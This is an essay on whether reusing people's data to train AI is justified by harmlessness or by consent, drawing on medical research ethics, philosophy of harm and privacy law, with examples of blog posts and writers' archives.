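# Harm or consent: what could justify reusing people's data to train AI

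## What it means to reuse someone's data

Secondary use is the use of data for a purpose other than the one for which people gave, recorded or published them. Researchers who study disease from old hospital files depend on it. So do companies that build AI systems, because the text, images and sound in their training sets mostly come from people who made them for other purposes. Orrù argues in *Are Publicly Available (Personal) Data ‘up for grabs’?* that without such reuse nobody could have developed large language models, which produce the text in chatbots such as ChatGPT. Medical ethicists have debated for decades whether secondary use is acceptable and what would make it so, and the question now concerns almost anyone who has published anything online.

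The European Union's regulation on the European Health Data Space, which begins to apply in March 2027, defines primary and secondary use of health data. Primary use means processing data to care for the person they describe, including for prescriptions and reimbursement. Secondary use means processing data for certain other purposes, beyond the one for which they were first collected or produced. Without the restriction to health, the definition of secondary use would also fit data such as blog posts.

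A hospital draws blood for a test and freezes what is left over, and years later a geneticist wants to sequence it to study an unrelated disease. The Congressional Research Service's *Updated Common Rule* describes the geneticist's options under the US federal rules on research with human subjects. If the original agreement did not cover the new study, the geneticist can find the patients and ask them, strip the identifiers from the samples, or ask a review board for a consent waiver, which is permission to go ahead without asking. A revision of the rules added broad consent, which people give in advance to a range of future studies. According to guidance from HHS (2018), the US health department, research on samples that carry a code in place of a name does not, under limited conditions, involve human subjects, so these consent requirements would not apply.

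*Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026), a study of AI models for medicine, used images and reports that hospitals had released for research after removing patients' identities. Review boards at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, at Stanford and at hospitals in Hanoi had approved collections and waived patient consent, while the Hospital Clínic de Barcelona had informed consent from every participant in its collection. The study gathered nothing new from patients, so it required no further approval or consent. A chest X-ray in one of these collections has therefore been reused twice, first when the hospital released it for research and again in the work on AI models, and the patient may not know about either.

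The third example is a blog post. A program that copies web pages in bulk picks it up, and an AI developer adds it to a training set. Researchers were collecting such posts long before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. The Blog Authorship Corpus holds 681,000 of them by 19,320 bloggers, and *PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) used journals and opinion pieces from 1999 to 2004 to test how well a language model could imitate 50 of their authors. Unlike the patients, the bloggers had made their material public. Orrù doubts that this is enough to justify reusing it, though many people think it is. She cites a review of 132 research articles that used social media and blog data. Two thirds did not discuss ethics, and most of those that offered a justification relied on the data being public. She also compares two services that used social media posts. Samaritans Radar, an app that let users choose people to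 monitor and scanned their tweets for signs of suicidal intent, closed within days under heavy criticism, while a similar service in New Zealand was reportedly widely accepted. Since both used social media posts, something other than the data being public must explain the different reactions.

### What a model does with a text

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are often billions of numbers. In training, a computer runs the model on a passage, finds the probability *p* it gave to the token that came next, and computes a penalty, −log *p*, which is larger when *p* is smaller. It then changes each parameter slightly to lower the penalty. Over enough text, the model learns grammar, facts and styles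 of writing. For example, a model trained on enough nineteenth-century Romantic poetry can produce new poems in a similar style (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

Pretraining is the first and largest round of training, and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. OpenAI's *Training data summary pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* describes datasets of trillions of tokens, which include some personal information and some material that may be protected by copyright. In datasets this large, one person's writing changes the model's parameters very little.

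In fine-tuning, a developer takes a finished model and continues the same training procedure on a small, chosen set of texts, so each text makes up a larger share of the data. If the set consists of one author's books, every step adjusts the parameters to fit that author's writing.

Prompting does not change the model's parameters. A user asks the model to write in someone's style, perhaps pasting in a few samples, and the model uses them only for that answer. The company that runs the chatbot may keep a log of the conversation, but that is ordinary storage. If the user gives only a name, the model relies on what it learned in pretraining, so it imitates famous people better.

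Prompting a model and fine-tuning it on an author's works can produce very different results. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared short passages that trained writers and AI models wrote in the style of 50 celebrated authors. Readers judged the passages in pairs without knowing the source. When the models worked from prompts, expert readers usually judged the human passage closer to the author's style, and the odds of their choosing the AI passage were 0.16 to 1. After the models were fine-tuned on an author's complete works, the odds were 8.16 to 1 in favour of the AI passage.

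For ordinary people, prompting has worked even worse. Sawant measured likeness with software that recognises authors. Writing by the same blogger scored 0.756 on average and writing by two different bloggers 0.626, while the model's imitations scored at most 0.508 against their targets, so they were less like the target's writing than another blogger's typically was. The model was fairly small and ran on a single desktop computer. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested six widely used commercial models on the style of 100 product reviewers, and most of the models failed too. Gemini 3 Pro appeared to succeed, but it was copying whole sentences from the samples. Those models date from January 2026 or before, and newer ones may well do better.

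People dispute what stays in a model after training, partly because lawsuits depend on the answer. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, the models keep no copies of their training data, and training only adjusts parameters slightly to reflect patterns. Elsewhere OpenAI acknowledges that a model may occasionally repeat widely quoted content. A model is too small to hold a full copy of its training data. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimate in *How much do language models memorize?* that GPT-style models can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. That is about 675 megabytes for the largest model they trained, which has 1.5 billion parameters, whereas a training set of trillions of tokens takes up terabytes. They also found that memorisation rises until this capacity is full, then declines as the model begins to generalise.

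A model that can't store all its training data can still store parts of it word for word. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) reports a search of the complete training data of three open models for matches with their output. When the prompts were everyday sentences, at most 3 in 10,000 outputs were at least 50 tokens long and appeared in full in a training document. When the researchers tried to provoke copying by prompting with the opening of a training document, the figure was between 14 and 52 in 10,000. With no prompt, the models often copied as much as under this attack, though most of what they copied occurs many times in the training data, such as licences and code. Long copies were also rare in the Portuguese test in *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), where the output followed the original for six words or fewer in over 99% of cases.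 These averages are little comfort to people whose data is copied. Barmina and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers extracted copyrighted books and personal identifiers from models.

*Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) reports that the passages a model memorised shared much more wording with the rest of the fine-tuning data than the passages it learned without memorising. The line that a blogger puts under every post would therefore probably come back verbatim sooner than a paragraph she wrote once.

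### One writer, two justifications

Suppose a writer has put 100,000 words of blog posts, reviews and stories online over ten years, or about 130,000 tokens. She also earns part of her living from commissioned columns. A developer may pretrain a model on her online words together with trillions of others. Somebody else may fine-tune an existing model on those words alone. At the rate that Chakrabarty and colleagues assumed, $25 per million tokens, one pass over them would cost $3.25. Or a stranger may paste three of her posts into a chatbot and ask for a fourth. All of these are secondary uses, because she published her words to be read.

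The harm-based justification for reusing data is that the reuse does people no harm, or little harm compared with its benefits. The consent-based justification is that the people concerned validly agreed to the reuse. Philosophers disagree about what harm is and what makes an agreement valid, but the everyday meanings are enough to start with.

The harm and consent standards often lead to the same conclusion. If a swindler has a chatbot imitate a writer's style in a message asking her mother for money, that is wrong by both standards. If the writer fine-tunes a model on her own posts to help draft her newsletter, that is acceptable by both.

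Suppose a developer pretrains a model on a writer's blog without telling her. Nobody ever asks the model for anything like her work, it never reproduces her sentences, she keeps her readers and editors, and she never finds out. On the harm-based view, there is nothing to object to, and any good the model does for its users counts in favor of the training. On the consent-based view, the developer did something it had no permission to do, and her ignorance makes that worse, since she cannot have agreed to a use she had never heard of. It is hard to argue that she agreed by publishing if she wrote the posts before such models existed.

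In the opposite case, a company offers the writer $2,000 for the right to fine-tune a model on her archive and sell columns in her manner. It warns her that her own editors may buy them. She needs the money and signs, and a year later two of her three editors have switched to the cheaper product. This is plausible, since Chakrabarty and colleagues put the median cost of fine-tuning on one author and generating a novel's length of raw text at $81, about 0.3% of what the trained writers in their study would charge. On the consent-based view, the arrangement is unobjectionable because she knew the risk and accepted it. On the harm-based view, it is objectionable if she loses more in commissions than she gained from the fee, unless the benefit to everybody else is large enough to make up for her loss. A defender of the harm-based view could reply that a person who knowingly accepts a gamble has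 not suffered harm in the relevant sense, but that reply makes consent part of the definition of harm.

Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, imagine a voice actor who records for a text-to-speech system on the understanding that it will narrate audiobooks. The same model could then produce hate speech in the actor's voice. That use would be harmful, and it would also be wrong on the consent-based view, because the actor agreed only to audiobook narration.

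### Why medicine, and where it stops helping

Medicine is the obvious source of precedents because doctors and researchers have had to answer both questions, often after doing serious damage. Pistilli and Trevelin trace informed consent from ancient Greek advice that physicians hide most things from the patient, through the Nuremberg Code that followed the medical atrocities of the Second World War, to the bioethics of the 1970s and after, which asks whether a person had the capacity to decide, adequate information and a free choice. This model handles secondary use badly because patients die or move house, and nobody can describe to them a study that nobody has yet thought of. Waivers, broad consent and the removal of names are all attempts to deal with this problem, and there is a record of how they turned out. The European Commission's *Reuse of health data* describes institutional safeguards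 such as controls on access to health records and lists of permitted and prohibited purposes. *Consentful-by-design* (2026), an article in *AI & Society*, argues in general terms for extending such safeguards to generative AI.

Researchers already train AI models on medical data. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) raises the question of whether a person who consented to one research project has also allowed their data into a general scientific model with uses that nobody foresaw. Existing consent forms and data agreements may not help much in answering it, since those described in *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) range from narrow restrictions on reuse to open-ended permission for future research on health and disease.

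Unlike a patient, though, a writer may have to compete with the product her data helped to make. A patient's blood may help a company develop a drug, but the drug will not do the patient's job. Patients mostly have to fear that an employer or an insurer will learn what they told a doctor. A writer can lose her income even if no secret gets out and no sentence is copied. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) describes fine-tuning on an author's books as a form of style extraction and says it has a strong potential to dilute the market for writers' work. The closest parallel in a hospital is probably the radiologist, whose written reports accompany the X-rays in some of the collections used to train medical AI. The waivers that the review boards granted covered the patients' consent, not the radiologists'.

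## What counts as harm, and what a harm-based justification claims

In the everyday sense, a developer who trains a model on a writer's blog without telling her does her no harm. That sense is less useful for deciding whether a writer is harmed when her editors switch to a cheaper product, or whether a patient is harmed when her records have a small chance of leaking.

### Two definitions of harm

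The American philosopher Joel Feinberg developed the most influential definition of harm in *Harm to Others* (1984), while asking what the criminal law may forbid. In his sense, an act harms a person only if it sets back her interests and wrongs her in doing so. Her interests are the things she has a stake in, such as her health, income or reputation, and an act sets an interest back if it leaves it in a worse state than it would otherwise have been in. An act wrongs her if it violates her rights. Feinberg observed that an earthquake can cause enormous harm in the ordinary sense, but only people can invade an interest. He also accepted the old legal maxim that a person who consents is not wronged, which, according to *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, limits his whole theory of what the state may punish. The writer who knowingly sold the right to imitate her therefore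 suffered no harm in Feinberg's sense, however much she lost.

On the counterfactual account, harm does not depend on rights. An act harms a person if it makes her worse off than she would have been without it, and the size of the harm is the difference. A person can therefore be worse off than before without the act having harmed her. Suppose a columnist earned $30,000 last year and $28,000 this year, after her newspaper began to print cheap AI-written columns beside hers. Without them the paper would have closed, and she would have earned $25,000. She earned $2,000 less than last year, but on the counterfactual account the AI columns left her $3,000 better off.

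The two definitions give different answers about competition. A shopkeeper who loses customers to a better shop across the street is worse off, but she had no right to those customers. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* discusses this example in the work of John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century philosopher who held that society may use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to others. Mark Tunick, one reader of Mill, concludes that the shopkeeper suffered no harm. The article argues that she did, but that society has good reasons to leave competition alone. A writer who loses work to a machine that writes like her is in a similar position, unless she has some right that the shopkeeper lacks.

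Feinberg's definition creates a difficulty for anyone who wants to justify data reuse on the grounds that it is harmless. Tahzib's *What Is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle* examines the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's view that judgements about harm depend on earlier judgements about rights. If Raz is right, we can't say whether a hospital harmed a patient by reusing her file until we have decided whether she had a right to be asked, which is the question the harm-based justification was supposed to answer. A harm-based justification that competes with consent therefore needs the plainer counterfactual sense of harm.

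Even the plainer sense of harm has critics. Holtug (2002) examined several definitions of harm, with and without rights built in, and concluded that none of them provides a plausible general limit on the law. If every negative effect counts as harm, for example, the limit protects very little liberty. But justifying a single reuse of one dataset is a narrower task, and for that it may be enough to estimate who would lose what.

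### Risk and offence

A risk of harm is a chance that harm will happen. Suppose a hospital releases 50,000 patients' records without names, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance for each record that somebody works out whose it is. On average, that will happen to five patients. Before the release, each patient's risk is tiny. Afterwards, about five patients may have lost a great deal, and the rest have lost nothing. "The harm is too small to matter" could describe the risk to each patient, but it would poorly describe what happens to the five.

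Offence is a passing, unpleasant state of mind, such as disgust or anger, that doesn't set back a person's interests. A blogger who learns that her posts are in a training set may be furious for an afternoon, but if she sleeps badly for months or closes her blog, her interests have been set back. The line between offence and harm isn't sharp. Feinberg made serious offence a ground for criminal law separate from harm. As Edwards explains in *Harm Principles*, Mill allows force against someone only to prevent harm, which protects harmless conduct, whereas Feinberg treats preventing harm as one good reason among others, so the state might still forbid conduct that harmed no one.

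### The argument step by step

The harm-based justification of a reuse has three premises:

1. The reuse sets back nobody's interests, or sets them back only slightly.
2. The reuse brings large benefits.
3. A use that does no harm, or little harm for a large benefit, is permissible.

If all three are true, the reuse is permissible even though nobody agreed to it. Defenders of this justification have in mind cases like a study of old hospital files that finds a cause of cancer without leaking any patient's name.

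There are two arguments here. If the reuse does no harm, its benefits aren't needed to justify it, and a pointless study would be as permissible as a valuable one. If it does a little harm, the justification depends on weighing that harm against the benefits. Simply adding up gains and losses would be a bad way to do this, because a million people who each gain a dollar could then outweigh one person who loses $100,000. Most defenders would want to limit how much any one person may lose, and the word "slightly" in the first premise sets that limit.

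The third premise makes a different claim from Mill's principle, though the two can look alike. Mill's principle limits what society may do to people who act harmlessly. One can agree with him that society should leave harmless lies alone and still think the liar did something wrong.

### The unnoticed nap

Arthur Ripstein's *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006) describes a case that seems to satisfy the first premise completely. While you are out, a stranger gets into your house without damaging the lock and takes a nap in your bed. He brings his own sheets, wears a hairnet and leaves everything clean, and you never find out. By the counterfactual test he did you no harm, because nothing in your life is worse than it would have been.

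Most people think the stranger wronged you anyway. If they are right, this is a harmless wrong, an act that wrongs someone without leaving them worse off. Ripstein argues that your house and bed are yours to use for your own purposes, and that the stranger wronged you by using them for his without your permission. He would replace the harm principle with a "sovereignty principle", under which the state protects each person's independence from the choices of others.

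A real case of this sort is *Dougherty v. Stepp*, decided in 1835 and reprinted in *Intentionally Inflicted Physical Harms*. A man went onto someone else's unfenced land with a surveyor and measured part of it, claiming it as his own, without marking a tree or cutting a bush. The trial judge told the jury that this was no trespass. The appeal court disagreed and held that every unauthorised entry is a trespass. It added that the law infers some damage from any such entry, if only trodden grass, even though its ruling did not depend on harm.

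One of two ways to defend the harm-based view against the nap example is to say that the stranger did set back an interest, namely your interest in controlling who comes into your home. This is plausible, and people pay for locks partly to protect that interest. But if losing control is a serious harm in itself, then every reuse without permission seriously harms someone, and only consent could justify it. The defender can avoid this conclusion by treating the loss of control as a small harm that large benefits outweigh. He then agrees with the supporter of consent that the loss matters but disagrees about how much. He also has to explain which wishes for control count, since a blogger may want her rivals never to read her public posts. Raz would say that we can't identify the wishes that count without already knowing her rights.

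Other defenders focus on the rule rather than the single nap. If strangers were free to sleep in any house as long as they left no trace, people would buy cameras and worry on holiday, and burglars would claim they had only come for a nap. Forbidding all such entries prevents harm, even though some of them are harmless. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* accepts that the law may have to prohibit a whole type of action for this reason. This explains well why there should be a law against entering houses, but it is weaker at explaining what the stranger did to you, because other people's burglaries and cameras have nothing to do with him. Edwards discusses four standard objections to the harm principle, including this one, that it misdescribes why we ought to forbid certain acts. He argues that one version of the principle survives all four.

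Applied to data, the rule-based reply concerns the effects of reuse as a general practice rather than of one study. If hospitals could reuse any file without asking, patients might stop telling doctors the truth. That would be a harm even if no single study caused any, and whether patients would do this is a question of fact.

Neither reply easily handles a case from Tadros (2011) about interference with self-sacrifice. If I lock you in a room to stop you from giving a kidney to a stranger, you end up healthier, but I have wronged you. Tadros finds sovereignty insufficient too, because it poorly explains why we should protect people who cannot make decisions for themselves, such as patients in a coma. He concludes that criminal law needs both principles. The chapter *Sovereignty and Consent* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion and gives neither priority.

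That seems right for data as well, partly because permission isn't always decisive even for houses. A hiker who breaks into an empty cabin in a blizzard has a much better excuse than the napper. Oberdiek (2024) argues in *The Trouble with Trespass* that people who enter out of necessity should not even have to pay. He points out that current law protects things more strictly than it protects bodies, which is a reason to be cautious about using trespass as a model. The two cases suggest that a large enough benefit can justify using what belongs to someone else, but that harmlessness alone can't. A medical study that might save lives is closer to the hiker's case, while a developer who copies diaries because they are convenient is closer to the napper's.

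The analogy is limited because a bed can hold only one stranger at a time, while any number of people can copy a file without taking it from its owner. It also fits medical records better than blog posts, which are more like the surveyor's unfenced field than a locked house. People who cross a field every day without permission rarely think they have wronged anyone.

### The baseline problem

The counterfactual test compares what happened with a baseline situation. When many people's data go into one product, the choice of baseline can decide whether a person counts as harmed.

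Ten columnists have put their archives online. A model trained on any six of the archives can write columns good enough to sell, and once those columns are on sale, each columnist loses $2,000 a year. A developer uses all ten archives. If it had left out any one of them, the other nine would still have been enough to make the product, and the owner of the missing archive would still have lost $2,000 a year. By the counterfactual test, using her archive did not harm her, and the same is true of the other nine columnists, even though the ten together lose $20,000 a year.

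If the developer uses exactly six archives, the test overstates the harm instead. Leaving out any one archive would have stopped the product and prevented the whole $20,000 loss. The test therefore counts each of the six uses as a $20,000 harm, for a total of $120,000, six times the real loss.

The obvious fix is to compare collecting everything with collecting nothing. The developer's single decision to take everything cost the columnists $20,000. This works as long as there is only one developer. But if a rival was about to release the same product, the columnists would have lost the money anyway, so by this test the first developer did no harm, and the rival can make the same argument.

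The philosopher Shelly Kagan has defended another repair for problems of this kind, which uses probability. Suppose the number of other archives in the set is equally likely to be anything from zero to nine. A given columnist's archive makes the difference only if exactly five others are in, which has a one in ten chance. The expected harm of adding her archive is therefore a tenth of $20,000, or $2,000, which is exactly what she stands to lose. But this result depends on not knowing how many others are in. A developer with trillions of tokens knows that one blog will not make the difference, so the expected harm of adding it is practically nothing.

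It makes more sense to judge the practice as a whole. A factory owner can't excuse the smoke from one chimney on the ground that the city's air would be bad even without it. Defenders of reuse have a further reason to accept this, because they should count harms the same way they count benefits. A study of 50,000 patients would almost certainly reach the same result with 49,999, so if one person's contribution does no harm because it is negligible, it does no good either.

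### Which harms, and whose job is it to prevent them?

People who object to data reuse mostly name four harms: exposure, discrimination, anxiety and lost income. The legal scholar Ignacio Cofone gives examples of the first two in *The Privacy Fallacy* (2023). Users of the site Kiwi Farms harassed Clara Sorrenti until she left her home for a hotel, then found her again by comparing the bedsheets in a photo she had taken with pictures online. His example of discrimination is Facebook, which let advertisers choose by race who saw housing advertisements. After a lawsuit it removed the "ethnic affinity" filter, but advertisers could still select people who liked Telemundo, a Spanish-language television network.

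Anxiety is harder to prove. In *Privacy Loss and Harm in an Era of Inference*, Zeide (2024) describes how the credit bureau TransUnion wrongly labelled thousands of people as potential terrorists in their credit reports. The US Supreme Court dismissed most of the claims because the people bringing them couldn't show that anyone outside the company had seen their reports. Lost income matters mainly where a product competes with the people whose work went into it.

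Copying a file can lead to someone being exposed, refused a flat or put out of work only if somebody does something further with the copy. Anxiety is the exception, since it can begin as soon as a person learns of the reuse. This has the awkward consequence that a company could reduce that harm by keeping the reuse secret.

Cofone argues that the law should worry less about how companies collect data and more about what they do with it. He starts from the failure of online consent. In an interview for the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Is Our Privacy Law Ready for the Age of AI?* (2026), he points out that "we share data with third parties" could mean renting a secure server or selling to data brokers, and a person who can't tell which has not consented to either. Reading more carefully wouldn't help much, because companies infer things from the data that nobody can foresee when clicking "I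 agree", including things about other people. The same data can also help or hurt depending on who has it, since your location is useful in an app that shows it to your partner but dangerous in the hands of a stalker.

Cofone would replace contract law, which governs agreements, with tort law, which makes people pay for harm they cause to others. A company that profits by using people's information against them, or by exposing them to known harms, would be liable for what they suffer, whether or not they had clicked a button to agree. His *Why AI Harm Escapes Accountability in the New Information Economy* compares this with driving, where a driver who kept to the speed limit may still have to pay for an accident.

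His idea of harm is wider than the counterfactual one. If a colleague reveals your hidden disability and a prejudiced employer fires you, he says, you have suffered two wrongs, and getting the job back repairs only one. The "privacy fallacy" of his title is valuing privacy in principle but protecting people only against the tangible consequences of losing it. So he doesn't straightforwardly support the harm-based justification, since he would count some reuses as harmful even though they left nobody poorer or in danger. But his rule probably doesn't cover a developer that quietly pretrains on a writer's blog, because the developer profits from her information without using it against her.

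In *Can Private Law Protect Privacy in Today's Economy?*, Bietti (2024) objects that lawsuits are slow and costly and leave the people with the least legal knowledge without a remedy. A company may also keep tracking people and treat compensation as a business cost. She grants that the best reply is that large enough payments might eventually deter companies. In *AI, Privacy, and the Politics of Accountability Part 1*, Cofone (2025) accepts much of this and wants to combine liability with rules made in advance, including bans on high-risk practices.

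Deterrence also depends on victims knowing they were harmed. Zeide points to software that decides which jobs or loans people see, where someone may never learn what they weren't shown. Suppose a company gains $50 from each person's data in a way that costs each of them $200, and one victim in ten finds out and wins in court. The company pays an average of $20 per person and keeps $30. To deter it, courts would have to award damages greater than the harm, or a regulator would have to look for cases that no victim reports. Zeide (2026), in *Recognizing Privacy Harm*, adds that a theory built on profitable exploitation fits schools and hospitals badly, because they often watch people to protect them.

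None of this refutes consent as a justification. Cofone says that consent matters in privacy and that mass online agreements don't amount to consent. A supporter of consent can accept his whole diagnosis and conclude that companies have been using the data without any justification. *In Defense of Privacy-as-Control (Properly Understood)* makes the related argument that critics wrongly reduce control over personal data to notices and consent buttons.

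## What consent does, and what a consent-based justification requires

If you invite a stranger to nap in your bed, he is a guest rather than a trespasser, even though the nap is the same. Consent is what philosophers call a normative power, the ability to change what people owe each other by saying so. In *Murky Consent*, the legal scholar Solove (2024) quotes Heidi Hurd's remark that consent "turns a trespass into a dinner party". The Blog of the APA's *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026) begins with an ornament on a friend's bookshelf. Taking it home would normally be theft, but it is fine if she has just offered it as a gift.

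Hurd also describes consent as making an action right that would otherwise have been wrong. Healey (2018), in *Consent, Rights, and Reasons for Action*, thinks this claims too much. Two surgeons who agree to have sex while they should be saving a patient's life don't wrong each other, but they still act wrongly. On Healey's account, a person who consents cancels a duty that someone owed to her in particular. She then has no complaint if he goes ahead, but other people may. If I let you eat my salad after you promised a friend not to, eating it wrongs your friend but not me.

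Consent may not even settle everything between the two people involved. In another of Healey's cases, a patient agrees to either of two operations, and the surgeon wrongs her by choosing the one he believes is worse for her. Similarly, a writer who sells a company the right to train on her archive gives up her complaint against the training, but not against the company publishing her home address from the files. A reader who buys columns the model generates, falsely believing she wrote them, also has a complaint. Valid consent therefore shows only that the company doesn't wrong her by doing what she agreed to. To conclude that the reuse is permissible, one must also establish that nothing else counts decisively against it.

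### Lending a camera

In *The ethics of biobanking*, the philosopher Neil Manson defends broad consent to research on stored blood and tissue. He uses the example of a borrowed camera to explain the scope of consent, which is what the person consenting has permitted. The camera's owner has a claim that other people leave it alone, and she has the power to make exceptions. She can lend it to one friend and not another, for one purpose, or for a weekend. If she says, "Take the camera but don't use it in the rain," a friend who uses it in the rain does so without permission, even though she lent it to him.

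The camera owner's power to consent is narrower than a power to give orders. An employer can tell an employee which client's account to work on this week, whereas the camera's owner controls nobody if nobody wants to borrow it. Manson points out that a patient who gives blood to a biobank can't insist that researchers study her disease, and can only agree or refuse when they ask.

If the owner hears a storm warning after handing over the camera, she can ring her friend and add the condition about rain, unless he is hiking out of reach. An owner can also give up this option in advance, for example by agreeing that someone borrowing her car to visit a sick relative can rely on having it. Manson sees nothing wrong with asking for permission on those terms, since the owner is free to say no.

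An AI developer is in some ways like the friend out of reach, except that the difficulty of withdrawing consent may never go away. Hugging Face's *I Clicked "I Agree", But What Am I Really Consenting To?* explains that removing the influence of someone's data after training is technically hard and may be impossible. During the 2023 Hollywood strikes, screen actors worried that a system trained on their performances could go on producing their likeness long after the use they had agreed to. A writer can still set a time limit, and the company can honour it by deleting the whole model, but it can't easily remove her contribution and keep the rest. She therefore has to think harder before agreeing than the camera's owner does.

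### Four premises

The consent-based justification of a reuse has four premises:

1. The person has a right that covers this use of the data.
2. Nothing overrides that right here, so the use needs her permission.
3. She gave valid permission.
4. The use stays within the scope of what she permitted.

If all four are true, the reuse does not wrong her, even if it leaves her worse off. People who complain that a company trained on their posts without consent assert the first two and deny that anyone got permission. The company can answer that they had no right over this use. If that is correct, it needed their permission no more than a tourist needs permission to photograph a street.

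The company could also accept that there is a right and argue that something overrides it, as the blizzard overrode the cabin owner's. European data protection law leaves a good deal of room for this. According to Solove, it lists six grounds on which an organisation may handle personal data, including consent, protecting someone's vital interests and the organisation's own "legitimate interests". An organisation that relies on a ground other than consent needs some other moral justification for the use, and will probably claim that the use does little harm.

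### What people have rights over

Manson considers property, privacy and the body as sources of a right to control samples and data. Property is the most doubtful. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether people own their blood once it has left them, personal information is awkward to treat as property, and property rights may be creations of law rather than basic moral rights. But he thinks that rights over the body and private information work like the camera owner's right, because they exclude others and let the holder make exceptions. For example, a patient who lets a clinician take blood for a diagnosis has not allowed the clinician to make modern art with it.

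Bodily rights help explain why the geneticist needs consent to reuse frozen samples, but not why anyone would need a blogger's consent to reuse her posts, which were never part of her body. Privacy covers many facts about people, such as a diagnosis, but it can't cover all of them. A neighbour who sees you loading suitcases into a taxi doesn't need your permission to learn that you are going away.

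Philosophers disagree about whether people keep a right to privacy over facts they never stated but that others can infer. Rumbold and Wilson argue in *Privacy Rights and Public Information* that people keep this right over once-private information they made public unintentionally, including things they didn't know anyone could infer. Mainz defends the opposite principle in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, that someone who gives up privacy over some information also gives it up over whatever follows from it. If a man posts every night about sleeping badly and software flags him as probably depressed, then on Mainz's principle he has no complaint about the inference. That fits ordinary life, where a friend may notice his posts getting gloomier and conclude the same thing. The principle is less convincing when the inference depends on software and patterns in thousands of other people's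 posts, because he could hardly have taken those into account when he wrote.

The philosopher Thomas Ploug has proposed a legal right against this kind of profiling from public data. A person could waive the right by consenting. Orrù objects that nobody could use the right effectively, since people can't check whether an unknown company is analysing something they posted years ago.

Privacy gives a writer little control over her published words, because she wanted people to read them. Copyright gives her more, since it lets her control copying, but it has exceptions and protects her wording rather than her facts or ideas. She can also sell it. If her newspaper owns the copyright in her columns, a developer may legally need the newspaper's permission rather than hers, even though she wrote them.

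Of the three, her writing style has the weakest claim to protection. It is neither secret nor part of her body, and copyright generally protects works rather than styles. If she had a general right over it, beginners who learned to write by copying her would have wronged her. The premise that she has a right over the use is easy to defend for a medical file, debatable for a blog post and hard to defend for a style, at least on these grounds.

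### When permission is valid

Andreotta, Kirkham and Rizzi (2021), in *AI, big data, and the future of consent*, use the bioethicist Tom Beauchamp's definition of informed consent. A person gives it when she intentionally authorises something, with substantial understanding and without substantial control by others. Simmons (1998), in *Consent*, adds a limit on what people can validly consent to. In most legal systems, an agreement to become a slave has no force, however freely someone made it.

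Consent requires understanding as well as information. A doctor can recite every risk to a patient who takes in none of them, which is why Australian medical bodies encourage doctors to ask patients to explain a procedure back in their own words. The patient doesn't need to know how the heart works, and Andreotta and colleagues say that people likewise don't need to know how algorithms work. A writer deciding whether to let her archive be used for training wouldn't need to understand the mathematics, but she would need to know that the model may learn to write like her, who will sell its output and to whom, and that she can't easily withdraw her contribution.

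Even then she might not foresee every use. In one of their examples, people let their phones share their location, typically to see the local weather or find the nearest hospital. Reporters later obtained a file of more than 50 billion location records from 12 million phones. Companies can use such data to follow individuals around a city, which the original permission did not cover. The problem is worse for AI because developers themselves often don't know what a model will be used for, as *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare* points out about patients' records.

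Permission must also be voluntary, which is harder to judge. Simmons excludes consent extracted by coercion, undue influence, exploitation or an unfair bargaining advantage. Being short of money doesn't by itself make a choice involuntary. If it did, few people could validly accept a job. So the writer who takes $2,000 for her archive has probably consented, unless the company exploited her situation, for example by giving her an hour to decide on the day her rent was due.

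Medical researchers have to make sure that patients who refuse to join a study still get their normal treatment, but someone who refuses an app's terms usually can't use the app. Curtin University reports that in a 2023 Australian survey, half of respondents believed they had no choice but to accept an organisation's terms if they wanted its service.

### Silence and guesswork

Express consent is a spoken or written yes, or an act such as signing a form. Tacit consent is given by staying silent or carrying on, and it can be real consent. If the chair of a small meeting proposes moving the next one to Tuesday unless anyone objects, people who say nothing have agreed. But this holds only if they know that the chair asked and that silence will count as agreement, and can object without much trouble.

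Many websites rely on the second kind without meeting those conditions. *Privacy Law's Consent Conundrum* (Elvy 2024) compares two formats for online contracts. In a "clickwrap", the user must click a button that says "I agree". In a "browsewrap", the terms sit behind a link, and the company treats anyone who keeps using the site as having accepted them. A US appeals court observed in 2022 that judges are more reluctant to enforce browsewraps, because users often don't know there are terms to accept. An opt-out raises the same problem. Solove cites a survey in which 0.5% of bank customers had opted out of having their data shared, and he attributes such inaction to inertia and inattention rather than agreement.

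Hypothetical consent is the consent a person would have given if asked. Doctors rely on something like it when they operate on an unconscious patient after a car crash, and they are surely right to. But the patient has not exercised any power over what they do. They act on her urgent interests and their best guess about her wishes, and it would be wrong to guess if she were awake. Similarly, if you take a ladder that your neighbour would gladly have lent you, she may not mind, but you still took it without her permission. The fact that someone would have agreed to a reuse of her data can be good evidence that the reuse suits her, so it supports a harm-based justification more than a consent-based one.

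### Is posting in public a yes?

Someone who posts on an open website agrees to be read by strangers, including people she dislikes, but that doesn't mean she agrees to whatever else readers do with the post. Tacit consent requires that people know about the proposed use and have a chance to object. Nobody told the bloggers of 1999 to 2004 that their journals would one day be used to test a machine's ability to imitate them, and they had no chance to object.

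Expecting something is different from permitting it. A person who posts today probably knows that AI companies collect posts, but that knowledge doesn't amount to consent. People who live on a street with many burglaries know the risk, but they don't consent to a burglary by staying there.

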